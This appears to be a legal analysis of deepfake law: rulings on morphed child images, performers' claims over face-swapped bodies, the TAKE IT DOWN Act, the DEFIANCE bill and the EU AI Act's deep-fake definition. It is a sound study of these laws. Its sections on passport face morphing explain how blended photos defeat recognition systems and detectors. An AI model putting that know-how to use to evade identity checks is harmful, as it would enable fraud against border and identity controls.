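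Clifford Mecham, a Texas man, put his granddaughters' faces on adult pornography. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld his conviction for possessing the images. *United States of America v. Clifford Laverne Mecham, Jr* (Costa, 2020) gives several reasons for siding with the Second and Sixth Circuits. The court held that one paragraph in *Stevens*, a case about animal videos, could not overrule decades of decisions that cite harm to a child's reputation and emotions. It said the Supreme Court had no reason to mention that harm in *Stevens*, since videos of animals could not cause it. It added that if the law could reach only pictures that record a crime of sexual abuse, many older prosecutions over authentic pictures would also fail, including that of a man who hid a camera in a bathroom.

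In Costa, the court identified the victim by the face but judged the severity of the conduct by the body. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend a longer term for material that portrays violence or sadistic conduct, and the trial judge had applied that increase. The court held that the increase did not apply, because the body was obviously an adult's and a reasonable viewer would not conclude that the picture showed someone in pain. The ruling lowered the recommended range from 97–121 months to 63–78 months.

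Anderson and Mecham both lost, but the disagreement still matters, especially when a defendant has only kept the pictures. In *State v. Zidel* (2008), New Hampshire's highest court held that the state could not punish possession of morphed images made with adult bodies. Costa expressly left open whether the right to keep obscene material at home might protect a morphed image, because Mecham had not raised the point. In August 2026, the Seventh Circuit accepted that defence for pictures of invented children. However, Lee's opinion in *Anderegg* cites in a footnote the Supreme Court's view that morphed images affect real children, so a defendant with a morphed image would find the ruling hard to use.

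Prosecutors now bring such cases over AI edits. David Tatum, a child psychiatrist in North Carolina, received a 40-year sentence for crimes that included using AI software to alter photographs of clothed minors. The Fourth Circuit affirmed the sentence in September 2025. Tatum had challenged one jury instruction and the sentence, so the court did not decide whether altered images are protected speech (Rushing, 2025). The opinion is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels.

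State laws also vary. *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (Jason, 2025) found that some states do not address morphed images at all. Alaska closed this gap in 2010 by extending its possession offence to a manipulated depiction of part of a real minor (Gray, 2021, *Do You Know It When You See It?*). That wording suits composites because only the face has to be the child's.

In *A Real Account of Deep Fakes*, Sobel (2026) objects to how courts have defended such bans. He argues that courts treat deepfakes as factual records, like photographs, rather than as fictional depictions, so that they need not ask whether the state may ban a picture for being outrageous. He thinks legislators are right to ban sexual deepfakes and that judges should confront the constitutional question openly. His criticism has some force against the reasoning about reputation. A viewer who knows that a picture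 is fake has no new reason to think badly of the child, so harm to reputation depends partly on viewers being fooled. Emotional harm does not depend on this, so it supports *Mecham* better.

### What the owner of the body can claim

In all these rulings, the victim is the person whose face appears. The other person in a composite is usually an adult performer. Klein (2026), in MIT Technology Review, interviewed Jennifer (a pseudonym), a psychotherapist who had made pornographic videos in her early twenties. In 2023, she ran her new professional headshot through a face-recognition program, which returned one of her old videos with another woman's face on her body. She recognized the video by its garish background. She described feeling like "part of somebody else's abuse".

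Statutes on intimate images rarely treat the person whose body is used in a composite as a victim, and New York's definition of "digitization" comes close to excluding that person. As New York Criminal Lawyer Blog's *Applying NY’s Revenge Porn “Digitization” Language to CSAM Crimes of Penal Law* quotes it, the term means realistically altering an image by using images of a person "other than the person depicted", or computer-generated ones. If the person depicted is the one whose face appears, the definition treats the person whose body was used only as a source of images.

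A performer whose body appears in a face-swapped video has two problems under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The first is that she must be identifiable, and the swap has removed her face. A tattoo or scar may be enough, but anyone can edit those out. Corey Silverstein, a lawyer who represents performers, told Klein that many clients say a body looks like theirs but cannot explain how they know. Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* notes the second problem, an exception for what the person "voluntarily exposed" in "a public or commercial setting". A performer who sold the original video exposed her body commercially. She could answer that she never exposed it under another woman's face, but the exception refers to what is depicted, which is mostly her own performance.

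Privacy claims fail for a similar reason. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Klein that American courts don't treat an unmarked body as an invasion of privacy because they cannot attribute it to anyone. A right of publicity may help some creators. Fortune (2024) reported that Carolina Samani, a creator in Miami, repeatedly complained to Instagram about an account that posted her content with a different face. Instagram removed the account only during the magazine's investigation. Kristin Grant, an intellectual-property lawyer, thought creators in that position could have a strong publicity claim, depending on the state. But publicity laws protect a likeness, and swapping the face removes the feature by which most people would recognise the creator.

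Most of the lawyers Klein consulted preferred copyright. It protects the recording, so the owner does not have to prove that anyone can recognise the body. Takedown Piracy, a company that enforces copyright for performers, computes a digital fingerprint from tens of thousands of visual data points in each video, and the fingerprint still matches after someone has replaced the face. But the right belongs to the recording's owner, which may be a studio. In the Cyrus case the owner would normally be the photographer or agency, so Dunham would have no copyright to enforce. Many of the sites also operate from countries where American copyright notices have little effect.

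The fingerprint may offer a better basis for a claim. For most synthetic depictions, only the maker knows the source, but a performer's original video is usually already public, and comparing the two can prove that the fake came from it. Legislators could therefore give the person whose body was used a right based on the fake's origin, whether or not anyone can recognize them. Liu and colleagues' proposal to require both people's consent for a swap would work this way. Such a right would need a safeguard against false claims, because performers can also be targets of abusive complaints. Hany Farid, a digital-forensics researcher at Berkeley, warned that people could report lawful pornography as non-consensual to have it removed.

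### One photograph that matches two people

The program found Jennifer because the swapped face still had her cheekbones, brow and chin, so a face swap can also be a blend. Passport security researchers have studied deliberate blends most closely, because two people may be able to use the same passport if its photograph is a well-made blend of their faces, which the researchers call a morph. One person applies for the passport and the other travels on it.

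To measure the risk, testers compare each morph with separate photographs of the people who went into it. *Printed and Scanned* (2026) defines the mated morph presentation match rate as the proportion of those comparisons that a face-recognition system accepts at a chosen threshold. Ulrich Scherhag and colleagues proposed a stricter version in 2017, which counts a morph only if every contributor matches:

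match rate = morphs that match all their contributors ÷ all morphs tested

Suppose testers make 100 morphs of two people each, and 95 match at least one contributor while 65 match both. Then 160 of the 200 comparisons succeed, so the looser rate is 80% and the stricter one is 65%. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) reports a "nearer match" rate for the contributor whom the morph resembles more and a "farther match" rate for the other. In the example these are 95% and 65%, and only the farther rate measures how often one picture passes for two people.

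The result depends heavily on the threshold. *Printed and Scanned* reports match rates at settings where the software wrongly accepts 1% or 0.1% of pairs of different people. At the looser setting, one stranger in a hundred would match an ordinary photograph, so a match there is weak evidence of a likeness. A single success can also mislead, so an international standard published in 2025 recommends a measure called Morphing Attack Potential. *Arc2Morph* (2026) explains that it takes account of how many photographs of each person a morph can match and how many recognition systems it can fool.

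The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main public tests. Its latest results, presented at a European workshop in May 2026, show that developers are getting better at detecting morphs but recognition algorithms are no better at rejecting them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. *FATE MORPH Part 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025) reports that the best detectors working from one photograph catch up to 100% of morphs when trained on morphs from the same software, while wrongly flagging 1% of genuine pictures. On morphs from unfamiliar software, the detection rate can fall well below 40%. Detectors that also have a trusted second photograph of the person catch between 72% and 90%.

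People accept morphs as well. In *Fraudulent ID Using Face Morphs* (2017), David Robertson, Robin Kramer and Mike Burton asked volunteers to match pairs of faces without warning them about morphs. The volunteers accepted a 50:50 morph as the person in the other photograph 68% of the time. Another group, given a short lesson on what morphs look like, did so 21% of the time.

### A 50:50 blend and an 80:20 blend

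Imagine that someone blends the faces of two unrelated women, Anna and Beth, into one intimate picture. Face-recognition software turns each face into a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow, and scores two faces by how closely their arrows align. A score of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Assume that two ordinary photographs of the same woman score 0.7, that Anna and Beth score 0 against each other, that the software declares a match above 0.4, and that the blend's arrow is the weighted average of theirs. If Anna's share is w, a new photograph of her scores

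0.7 × w ÷ √(w² + (1 − w)²)

against the blend, and Beth's score follows by swapping the shares.

| Blend | Anna's score | Beth's score | Who matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.49 | 0.49 | Both |
| 80:20 | 0.68 | 0.17 | Anna only |

Beth stops matching once Anna's share passes about 59%. The exact figure depends on the assumptions, and measured scores will differ because real software blends pictures instead of arrows. The useful result is that the minor contributor's match score drops sharply.

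No likeness law or intimate-image statute says a picture can depict only one person, so the 50:50 blend can depict both women. Each would have to show that people who know her recognise her in it. That is uncertain, because Anna's friends might see a stranger who looks a little like her. The volunteers in the 2017 study judged people they did not know, and people who know the women may be harder to convince. If neither woman's friends recognise her, the picture depicts neither of them under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, even though software matches it to both.

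The 80:20 blend depicts Anna. A maker who mixed in a fifth of Beth's face in order to deny that the image showed Anna would gain nothing under a recognition test. A viewer could not detect Beth in the image, but on the origin account, by which a picture depicts whoever the maker copied, her claim would equal Anna's. The maker did use Beth's photograph without asking, and European data protection law can address that use directly if she is identifiable in the photograph itself.

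NIST's *FATE MORPH* page announces a new test of "demorphing", in which algorithms try to recover the original faces from a morphed photograph. If demorphing becomes reliable, Beth could prove that her face was used in a picture even if nobody can recognize her in it. Courts would then have to decide whether such proof matters. It would not matter under laws that depend only on whether a person is recognizable.

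### Faces shaped by thousands

Adding contributors to a composite lowers its similarity to each of them, as shrinking one person's share does for that person. With equal shares and the same assumptions, a composite of three people scores 0.40 against each and barely matches, one of four scores 0.35 and does not match, and one of a thousand scores about 0.02. A typical image model output is even less similar to any one person in the training data.

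Most statutes do not protect the people whose images are combined into a composite. The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the digital replica laws require an identifiable individual, and none of the contributors is identifiable in the result. The face will match some strangers by chance, but they need not be among the contributors. The exceptions are laws that do not require a victim, such as the British pseudo-photograph offence and the American ban on obscene images of minors.

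Many people think a composite still wrongs the people whose images went into it. Lee noted in *Anderegg* that training data can include abuse images, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found hundreds of them in a public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. After the *Anderegg* ruling, the child-protection group PACT objected that a model's output depends on the existing pictures it was trained on. On this view, an image that shows no identifiable child still exploits the children in those pictures.

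Adult performers make a related complaint about the use of their work. AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat* describes fake nudes of sex workers as made by "ripping off other sex workers' labor". Performers can rarely prove that their work was used, because companies seldom disclose their training data, but Farid told Klein that it was a reasonable assumption given how much pornography is online. Silverstein said that older contracts may let a publisher use a recording with any technology invented later. Performers who signed them were thinking of the move from videotape to DVD. Stephen Casper, an AI researcher at MIT, argued that using their recordings to train a generator is in a sense non-consensual even if it is legal.

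The usual reply is that a company does wrong a child by training on a picture of that child's abuse, but the wrong occurs when the company copies the picture, whatever the model later generates, if anything. The origin account has the same flaw here as with generated faces. If everyone in the dataset counted as depicted, nobody could publish even a generated landscape without the consent of millions. Sobel's distinction also applies, since an authentic abuse image records what somebody did to a child, and an output that only drew on that image does not.

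Supporters of the argument can answer that victims then have no practical remedy, because they do not know that their pictures are in the dataset and cannot trace them in the output. Remedies against the developer would avoid this problem because, like Britain's offence on image generators, they need not depend on any particular picture. For example, the US Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum, a photo-storage company, of misleading customers about face recognition. In a 2021 settlement, it required the company to delete the models it had trained on their photographs, without any customer having to find her own face in the software's output.

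The developer's argument about millions of contributors weakens as the training set shrinks. Hundreds of abuse images are a tiny fraction of a training set of more than five billion pictures. But users can adapt a general model with a few dozen photographs of one person, and its pictures will then usually look like her. She is identifiable in them under any of the tests above, and the developer's argument no longer applies to her.

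## How real it must look: "indistinguishable" and "falsely authentic"

A depiction can show a recognisable person and still fall outside a law because it doesn't look real enough. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers a fake intimate picture only if a reasonable person could not tell it from an authentic one. The EU's AI Act covers a fake that would wrongly appear authentic or truthful to a person, so it depends on what a viewer would believe rather than on what a viewer can detect. Belief and detection can differ, because someone who distrusts everything online may find no flaw in a clip and still not believe it.

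### The wording of "digital forgery"

The U.S. Congress defined a digital forgery as an intimate depiction of an identifiable individual that someone made or altered with software, AI or any other technological means. A reasonable person viewing the depiction "as a whole" must also find it "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". A fake made by hand in Photoshop counts if it meets this standard.

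Most victims have never posed for an intimate picture, so the reasonable person usually has to compare a synthetic one with an imagined original. A former partner might notice that a scar is missing, but an ordinary viewer has never seen the victim undressed and would not. Under the Act, therefore, the victim's friends can show that the picture is identifiably of her, but whether it looks real depends on how a stranger would see it.

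The phrase "as a whole" prevents a defendant from escaping liability because of one flaw, such as a badly drawn hand in an otherwise convincing picture. It can also help defendants, because a few seconds in which the face visibly glitches may reveal to the viewer that a whole two-minute video is fake, even if most of its frames would look authentic on their own.

The 2025 Act uses "indistinguishable" without a qualifier or an explanation, whereas Congress's 2003 definition of child pornography explained the word as "virtually indistinguishable". However close the resemblance must be, public scepticism should matter little, because people who doubt every picture still can't tell a fake from a genuine one. Fewer depictions would meet the definition only if ordinary viewers got better at spotting fakes, or if fakes got worse.

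Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, publishing a forged intimate picture of an adult carries up to two years in prison, the same as publishing an authentic one without consent. For pictures of minors the maximum is three years. The maximum for threatening to publish a picture of an adult is two years if the picture is authentic and 18 months if it is forged. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that Congress did not define "publish", so a court might hold that sending a fake to one person in a direct message is not an offence.

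The same analysis raises a doubt about whether platforms must remove digital forgeries on request. The removal duty covers any "intimate visual depiction" and does not mention forgeries. The better argument is that it includes them, because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction. On that reading, the duty would also have no realism test, so a woman could demand the removal of a clumsy fake that was too obvious to support a prosecution. One could argue instead that Congress used two terms for two kinds of picture, and that platforms only have to remove authentic ones.

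### The first prosecutions

The first conviction under the Take It Down Act came on 7 April 2026, when James Strahler of Ohio admitted cyberstalking, producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse and publishing digital forgeries, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He had harassed at least six women and sent AI-generated explicit videos of one of them to her co-workers. Because he pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide whether his fakes were indistinguishable from authentic pictures. A judge sentenced him to 15 years on 8 September, as Cole reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026). A single count of publishing a forgery carries at most three years, so the sentence mainly reflects his other crimes.

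In May 2026 federal prosecutors in Brooklyn charged Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez in separate cases. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Shannon posted at least 360 albums of fakes showing about 90 women, and that Hernandez posted about 113 albums showing about 50, some of whom were not public figures.

The Hernandez case could test the phrase "as a whole". The complaint alleges that Hernandez's albums contained ordinary pictures of women that morphed into explicit ones. A defendant could argue that anyone who watches an ordinary photograph turn into a nude one knows the nude is fake. The prosecution could reply that each picture is a separate depiction, and that the last one would pass as authentic. That reply seems stronger for an album of separate pictures than for a single continuous video.

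In June 2026 the U.S. government seized two domains, CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, in its first domain seizure under the Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, the domains carried hundreds of thousands of fake pornographic pictures and videos of women, including politicians, journalists and athletes. A federal judge found probable cause that people were using the domains to violate the Act. Italian police had alerted U.S. authorities, who shared their evidence with France. French police arrested a suspect in Nice.

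### Sites that admit their pictures are fake

Both domain names contain the word "fake", so a visitor to CFAKE.com had every reason to know that the pictures were not genuine. The pictures might therefore not be digital forgeries, depending on whether the reasonable person looks only at the picture or also at the page around it.

A defendant would argue that viewing a picture "as a whole" means viewing it as people actually meet it, with the site's name, the heading and any label, and that a reasonable person who has just typed "fake" into a browser can tell these pictures from authentic ones. Any ambiguity in the wording would also tend to favour the defendant. The defendant could add that American courts are wary of punishing speech that deceives nobody, and some judges would prefer a narrow reading that avoids the constitutional question.

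Prosecutors would answer that the Act requires comparing one "visual depiction" with another, and that a web page's heading, like a museum caption, is not part of the picture. On this view "as a whole" means the whole picture. Congress listed exceptions, including law enforcement and medical use, but none for labelled fakes. The Act also counts psychological harm, which the person depicted can suffer even if every viewer knows the picture is false. If labels mattered, a publisher could avoid the law by adding one word to a page, and the same file would become a forgery again once somebody copied it to another site without the label.

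The prosecutors' reading fits the grammar better, and under it a picture's legal status doesn't change each time someone reposts it. But if the word "FAKE" runs across the picture itself, the label is part of the depiction, and an ordinary viewer can easily tell the picture from an authentic one. The most natural reading therefore covers a picture with a disclaimer underneath but perhaps not one with a large watermark, although the woman may suffer as much from either.

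The New Jersey seizure only weakly supports the prosecutors, because a judge deciding on a warrant normally hears only from the government and needs far less proof than a criminal conviction requires. Nobody was there to argue that the sites' names meant the Act didn't cover the pictures.

### What the DEFIANCE bill would change

The Senate has passed a bill that addresses labels directly, though only for civil claims. U.S. Congress' *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025) uses the same "indistinguishable" test, also judged by a reasonable person viewing the picture as a whole. A picture that meets this test counts as an "intimate digital forgery" even if a label, accompanying information or the setting "states or implies that the visual depiction is not authentic". One of the bill's findings is that labels do not reduce the harm to victims.

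Under the definition, a forgery must also falsely represent either the person or the conduct or content that makes the picture intimate. That covers both a face placed on someone else's body and a clothed photograph from which software has removed the clothes. The bill would let a victim use information displayed with a picture, such as a name in a caption, to show that she is identifiable, which the 2025 Act may not allow.

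The bill would let victims sue anyone who makes a forgery intending to disclose it, discloses one, or solicits and receives one. They could also sue someone who made a forgery with no plan to share it, if the maker knew or recklessly ignored that the person depicted had not consented and was likely to be harmed. Victims would have ten years to sue, and those who won could choose fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

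If the bill becomes law, it could weaken the government's position in criminal cases because it leaves the definition in the TAKE IT DOWN Act unchanged. A defendant could point out that Congress expressly addressed labels in the civil statute but not in the criminal one, and courts usually assume that such differences are deliberate. Prosecutors could answer that the new clause only spells out what the shared wording already meant. Adding the same clause to the criminal definition would remove the defendant's argument.

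The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, but CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reported on 17 November that it had stalled in the House. If the House does not vote before this Congress ends, supporters will have to start again, as the digital-rights group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*

### The AI Act's "deep fake"

Article 3(60) of the AI Act, which covers much more than intimate pictures, defines a deep fake as an image, video or audio clip made or altered with AI that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and that a person would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful". Professional users of AI who fail to disclose a deep fake face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

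On 20 July 2026 the European Commission published guidelines that divide this definition into four criteria, all of which the content must meet. The guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably follow them.

The criterion of resemblance requires the content to be very similar to its subject, but it need not be an exact copy. The person using the AI must compare the two objectively, considering distinctive features among other things. The criterion of existence requires the subject to be real or at least realistic, a reading that has drawn criticism. The subject must also belong to one of the listed categories, which exclude very little. For example, "entities" means animals and other living things, and "events" means any realistic scene.

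Under the criterion of false appearance, content can falsely appear *authentic*, meaning that viewers are wrong about its source or how it was made, or falsely appear *truthful*, meaning that they are wrong about the facts it conveys. One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is an avatar of a company's chief executive congratulating the staff. Even if the praise is sincere and the executive approved every word, the staff would wrongly think they were watching a recording of the executive speaking.

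The definition applies regardless of intent or consent. In a commentary on the guidelines, the law firm Reed Smith (2026) notes that businesses had hoped for a narrower one. It points to companies that sell synthetic voices, which may need to disclose a voiceover even when the speaker agreed to it and nobody meant to deceive. The definition is broad, but the duty is only to disclose, and the same definition would be hard to defend in a law that imposed prison sentences.

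Context matters much more than it does in the American definition. The Commission requires an assessment of the content's message, where people will see it and what they expect there. Cinema audiences don't expect a spaceship to be real, so ordinary special effects are not deep fakes. Photorealism makes a finding more likely but does not decide it. The Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

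| Deep fake | Not a deep fake |
|---|---|
| Cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's presenters discussing the news | A cloned voice for a character in an audiobook, if listeners are not misled about the narrator |
| A film with a wholly AI-generated actor, or a real actor made to look younger | Real actors, unaltered, in front of an AI-generated background |
| An advertisement that makes a product look better than it is | A real car against AI-generated scenery, if the car looks as it really does |
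| A video of someone resembling a politician giving a speech | A cartoon made from an existing picture of a historical event |
| Two real footballers in front of a building like a stadium | A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower |

The Commission treats minor technical changes, such as colour correction, as too slight to turn existing material into a deep fake.

### No average viewer

The AI Act uses a version of the reasonable-person test for a different duty in the same article, the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. A company need not tell them if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The Commission rejects any such average-person standard for deep fakes. Whoever makes the content has to consider everyone they can reasonably foresee seeing it, including children, the elderly and people who know little about AI. If the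 content would fool those people, it may be a deep fake.

If a clip fools one adult in ten but half of children under ten, a judge applying the American test would probably find that a reasonable person can tell it from a genuine recording. Under the guidelines, the same clip would likely count as a deep fake on a video site popular with children, but may not in a newsletter for film editors.

The Commission's approach suits a rule that only requires a label, because an average-viewer test ignores the people who most need one. But its results are hard to predict. A company can guess what an ordinary adult would think, but it has little evidence about what the least experienced members of its audience would believe. The Commission limits this problem by not requiring companies to anticipate every later use. For example, a company that shows a clip only to subscribers need not assume that the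 general public will see it. Reed Smith advises businesses to record who they expect to see their content and where. These records would also be their best evidence if a regulator disagreed.

### People who could exist

Article 3(60) refers to "existing persons", but the Commission considers it enough that the subject "can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". Its guidelines expressly include realistic AI avatars and personas. Under this reading, the invented mayor arrested on the town hall steps would be a deep fake even if the town hall were invented too. The definition excludes only subjects that defy nature and have no potential to mislead, such as dragons, elephants driving cars and people who fly unaided.

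The Commission includes invented but plausible subjects because the duty is meant to protect the audience, and such subjects can be "a major source of deception, manipulation and disinformation". An invented doctor recommending a medicine, or an invented eyewitness to an explosion, can mislead people as badly as a clone of a real one.

The strongest objection to the Commission's reading is that "existing" normally describes something that exists, and the legislature could have written "realistic". The reading also makes the word almost redundant, because the test of false appearance would already exclude a dragon. To establish resemblance, the guidelines require an objective comparison between the content and the subject it simulates, but an invented woman has no original to compare her with. Companies facing large fines can fairly complain that the word should have its ordinary meaning.

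The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services, lists marking realistic fakes among the measures that very large platforms may take against serious risks. It uses nearly the same phrase about existing persons as the AI Act, but applies to fakes made with any tool. The Commission identifies differences between the two provisions in the technology covered and in who has the duty, but none in the meaning of "existing". If the broad reading of that word, which includes invented people, applies to both laws, the Digital Services Act also covers invented people made without AI.

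A literal reading, however, is less clear-cut than its supporters suggest. By the calculation for face-matching software, an invented face matches about 60 real residents of a country of 60 million. If software can establish resemblance, nearly every invented face resembles existing persons. To avoid this result, defenders of the literal reading would have to say that the maker must have had a particular person in mind, but the definition doesn't mention intention.

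The dispute also affects fewer cases than it seems, because the list includes objects, places and events. An invented soldier in a real city resembles an existing place, and an invented customer holding a real drink resembles an existing object. The dispute matters mostly for depictions in which everything is invented, such as a company website's portrait of a consultant who does not exist. The Act's purpose favours covering that portrait, but its wording does not. If the Court of Justice takes the wording seriously, it could reject the Commission's reading with little effect on political or commercial fakes.

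### Labels and satire in Europe

Under the AI Act, a labelled deep fake is still a deep fake. Otherwise, the duty to label would disappear as soon as someone complied with it. People must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, so a hidden machine-readable mark from the company that made the AI system is not enough. A label also does not make harmful material lawful. The Commission states that a non-consensual intimate picture remains illegal under other laws even if it is labelled.

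When a deep fake forms part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the maker must still disclose it but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work. Reed Smith suggests a notice at the start or a line in the end credits. The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly, so the nature of the work must be clear to its audience from its style, its context or their expectations. The ordinary disclosure duty applies if the work is ambiguous or if it both informs and entertains.

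In the guidelines' examples, a manipulated picture that puts a politician in a scene plainly meant to mock a policy counts as satire, but a picture of celebrities doing something that never happened, with no satirical or fictional purpose, does not. Satire so absurd that nobody in the foreseeable audience would believe it is not a deep fake and carries no duty, so the lighter duty applies only to satire realistic enough to fool someone.

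### Election laws in American courts

Several American states have applied a test much like the European one to election material, but courts have been less favorable to it. California's AB 2839 covered audio or video that someone intentionally made or altered so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 17 September 2024. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, the law barred people from knowingly and maliciously distributing election communications with such content in the 120 days before an election and, in some cases, for 60 days afterwards. Any recipient could sue.

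Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, sued the same day. He had made a mock campaign advertisement with a synthetic version of Kamala Harris's voice. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), California defended the law as a restriction on knowing falsehoods that cause tangible harm, and relied on the law's safe harbour for satire and parody. The safe harbour required a disclaimer at least as large as the largest other text on the screen. In October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of the law, noting that a disclaimer of that size would fill the screen in Kohls's video.

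In August 2025, Mendez (2025) granted the challengers summary judgment in *Kohls v. Bonta*, deciding the case without a trial. According to the *Kohls v. Bonta* case page of the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, he held the entire law unconstitutional and found its boundaries for electoral harm too unclear. The criticism about electoral harm would apply however realistic a clip had to look. A convincing fake of a politician is still political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly.

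Earlier that month, Mendez also struck down AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to elections. Elon Musk's company X was among the challengers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The ruling rested on Section 230, the federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California appealed in September 2025, and the challengers filed their answer in March 2026, according to HLLI. The appeals court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

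Minnesota's law covers a recording so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the person depicted said or did something that they did not. Kohls and Mary Franson, a state legislator, challenged the law in September 2024. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it, without deciding whether it is constitutional. She found that Kohls lacked standing because he labelled his videos as parody and the law therefore did not apply to them, and that Franson had waited too long to sue. X brought its own challenge in April 2025, and neither suit appears to have overturned the law by December 2026.

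A defendant who runs a site of labelled fakes might cite the Minnesota ruling in a TAKE IT DOWN Act case, but the comparison is imperfect. Minnesota's test depends on what a viewer would believe, which a parody label changes. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's test is whether the fake is "indistinguishable" from a genuine picture, and a label doesn't change how the picture itself looks.

### One clip in five settings

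Suppose a consultant working for the mayor's opponent uses AI to make a short, lifelike clip showing the mayor nude, and publishes it online without her consent. She is identifiable, and the clip causes her distress. Whether the clip meets each definition depends on how and where people see it.

| Setting | Digital forgery (TAKE IT DOWN Act) | Intimate digital forgery (DEFIANCE bill) | Deep fake (AI Act, as the Commission reads it) |
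|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, with no label | Yes | Yes | Yes, and the consultant has failed to disclose it |
| Label beneath it saying "AI-generated" | Probably, if the viewer judges only the picture | Yes | Yes, but the disclosure duty is met |
| Redrawn as a cartoon | No | No | Probably not |
| On a well-known satire page, with no label | Probably, unless the setting or public concern excludes it | Yes, though public concern could defeat her claim | Yes, if part of the foreseeable audience would believe it |
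| Low resolution | Yes, if she remains identifiable | Yes, if she remains identifiable | Yes |

Adding a label meets all of the AI Act's requirements for the consultant, but it does not help him under the DEFIANCE bill. The bill is right in the mayor's case, because a label will not stop her constituents from seeing or sharing the clip.

The cartoon is not covered because nobody would mistake it for a recording. The European definition leaves some room for doubt, because content can be a deep fake if it appears *truthful* without appearing authentic. People trust courtroom sketches as reports of what happened, even though they are drawings, so an AI-made sketch of the mayor in the dock might well persuade readers that she was on trial. The Commission gives an example of a cartoon that falls outside the definition, but that cartoon is made from an existing picture of a historical event. The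 example does not settle whether a drawing that invents an event is a deep fake.

For a clip on the satire page, the consultant has an extra argument under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which excludes depictions of "a matter of public concern". A joke about a mayor's policies is plainly of public concern, but it is much less clear that a depiction of her naked body is, even if the caption mentions her policies. He could make the same argument under the DEFIANCE bill, which would extend to forgeries the exceptions in the 2022 federal law on intimate images, including one for matters of public concern. In Europe, the page's reputation helps him only if the foreseeable readers know it, and a clip he designs to spread beyond the page will reach people who don't.

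Low resolution makes the fake more convincing, because blur hides errors that might reveal it and many authentic clips are also blurred. The experiment with security footage of lecturers suggests that people who know her would still recognise her almost as well. If the consultant blurs the clip until even people who know her cannot recognise her, neither American definition applies. The Commission's reading would still cover it, because it is enough that the blurred woman could plausibly exist.

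## Partial edits: when an altered photograph counts as synthetic

Many fakes of real people are authentic photographs in which someone has changed only part of the picture, as when software added handcuffs to the picture of the mayor. Legislators can't set the limit by the amount of change, because a small edit can do more harm to a person's reputation than a large one. The European labelling rules depend instead on whether the edit changes what the picture means, and rules on intimate images depend on what the edit exposes that the original didn't.

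### What a phone does to a photograph

Software alters every digital photograph before anyone sees it. Meding and Sorge (2024), in *What constitutes a Deep Fake?*, describe the usual steps. Each point on a typical sensor records only red, green or blue light, so the camera has to estimate the other two colours. It then hides faulty pixels, removes noise, corrects lens distortion, adjusts the colours and sharpens the edges, often without the photographer knowing. If processing alone made a picture synthetic, nearly every digital photograph would qualify.

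Some phones also add detail that the camera did not capture. In March 2023 a Reddit user showed that certain Samsung phones add the moon's texture to photos of it, even when the phone is pointed at a picture of the moon on a computer screen. Samsung confirmed within days that it used deep learning to improve such shots. Meding and Sorge still consider most of these photos authentic, because the moon's appearance hardly changes, so the added detail is accurate, and because the result is closer to what people see than the unprocessed shot. They would treat a photo as a deep fake if the software mistook something else for the moon. The same might apply if viewers assumed that a blurry object beside the sharpened moon really had no detail.

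That reasoning works for few subjects other than the moon. If a phone sharpened a distant, blurred face in the same way, it would have to fill in features the camera didn't capture, and the result might look like somebody else.

Google's Best Take feature can change the meaning of a group photograph. From a burst of shots taken on a Pixel phone, the software can replace one person's face with the same person's face from another shot, so that everybody is smiling with their eyes open. Every face is authentic, but the group never looked like that at any single moment. Meding and Sorge point out that a mood can change within the feature's ten-second window. If someone stopped smiling while the others laughed at a joke at that person's expense, the edited picture would show that person enjoying it. They conclude that such a picture may well be a deep fake under the AI Act.

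The Act separately requires companies that supply generative AI to mark its output in machine-readable form. It exempts systems that perform "an assistive function for standard editing" and systems that do not substantially alter the input data "or the semantics thereof", meaning what the content conveys. Meding and Sorge doubt that Best Take is standard editing. Panoramas also combine several shots, but Best Take targets a person's expression, and Google markets it as a special feature.

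They object more strongly to an exemption for small changes to the data. To show why, they added a stylised pistol to one copy of a photograph and slightly changed the brightness around a hand in another. Both copies differed from the original by the same amount on a common measure, the root mean square difference. If an edit changes a share p of the pixels by d brightness levels each and leaves the rest alone, this measure equals

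d × √p

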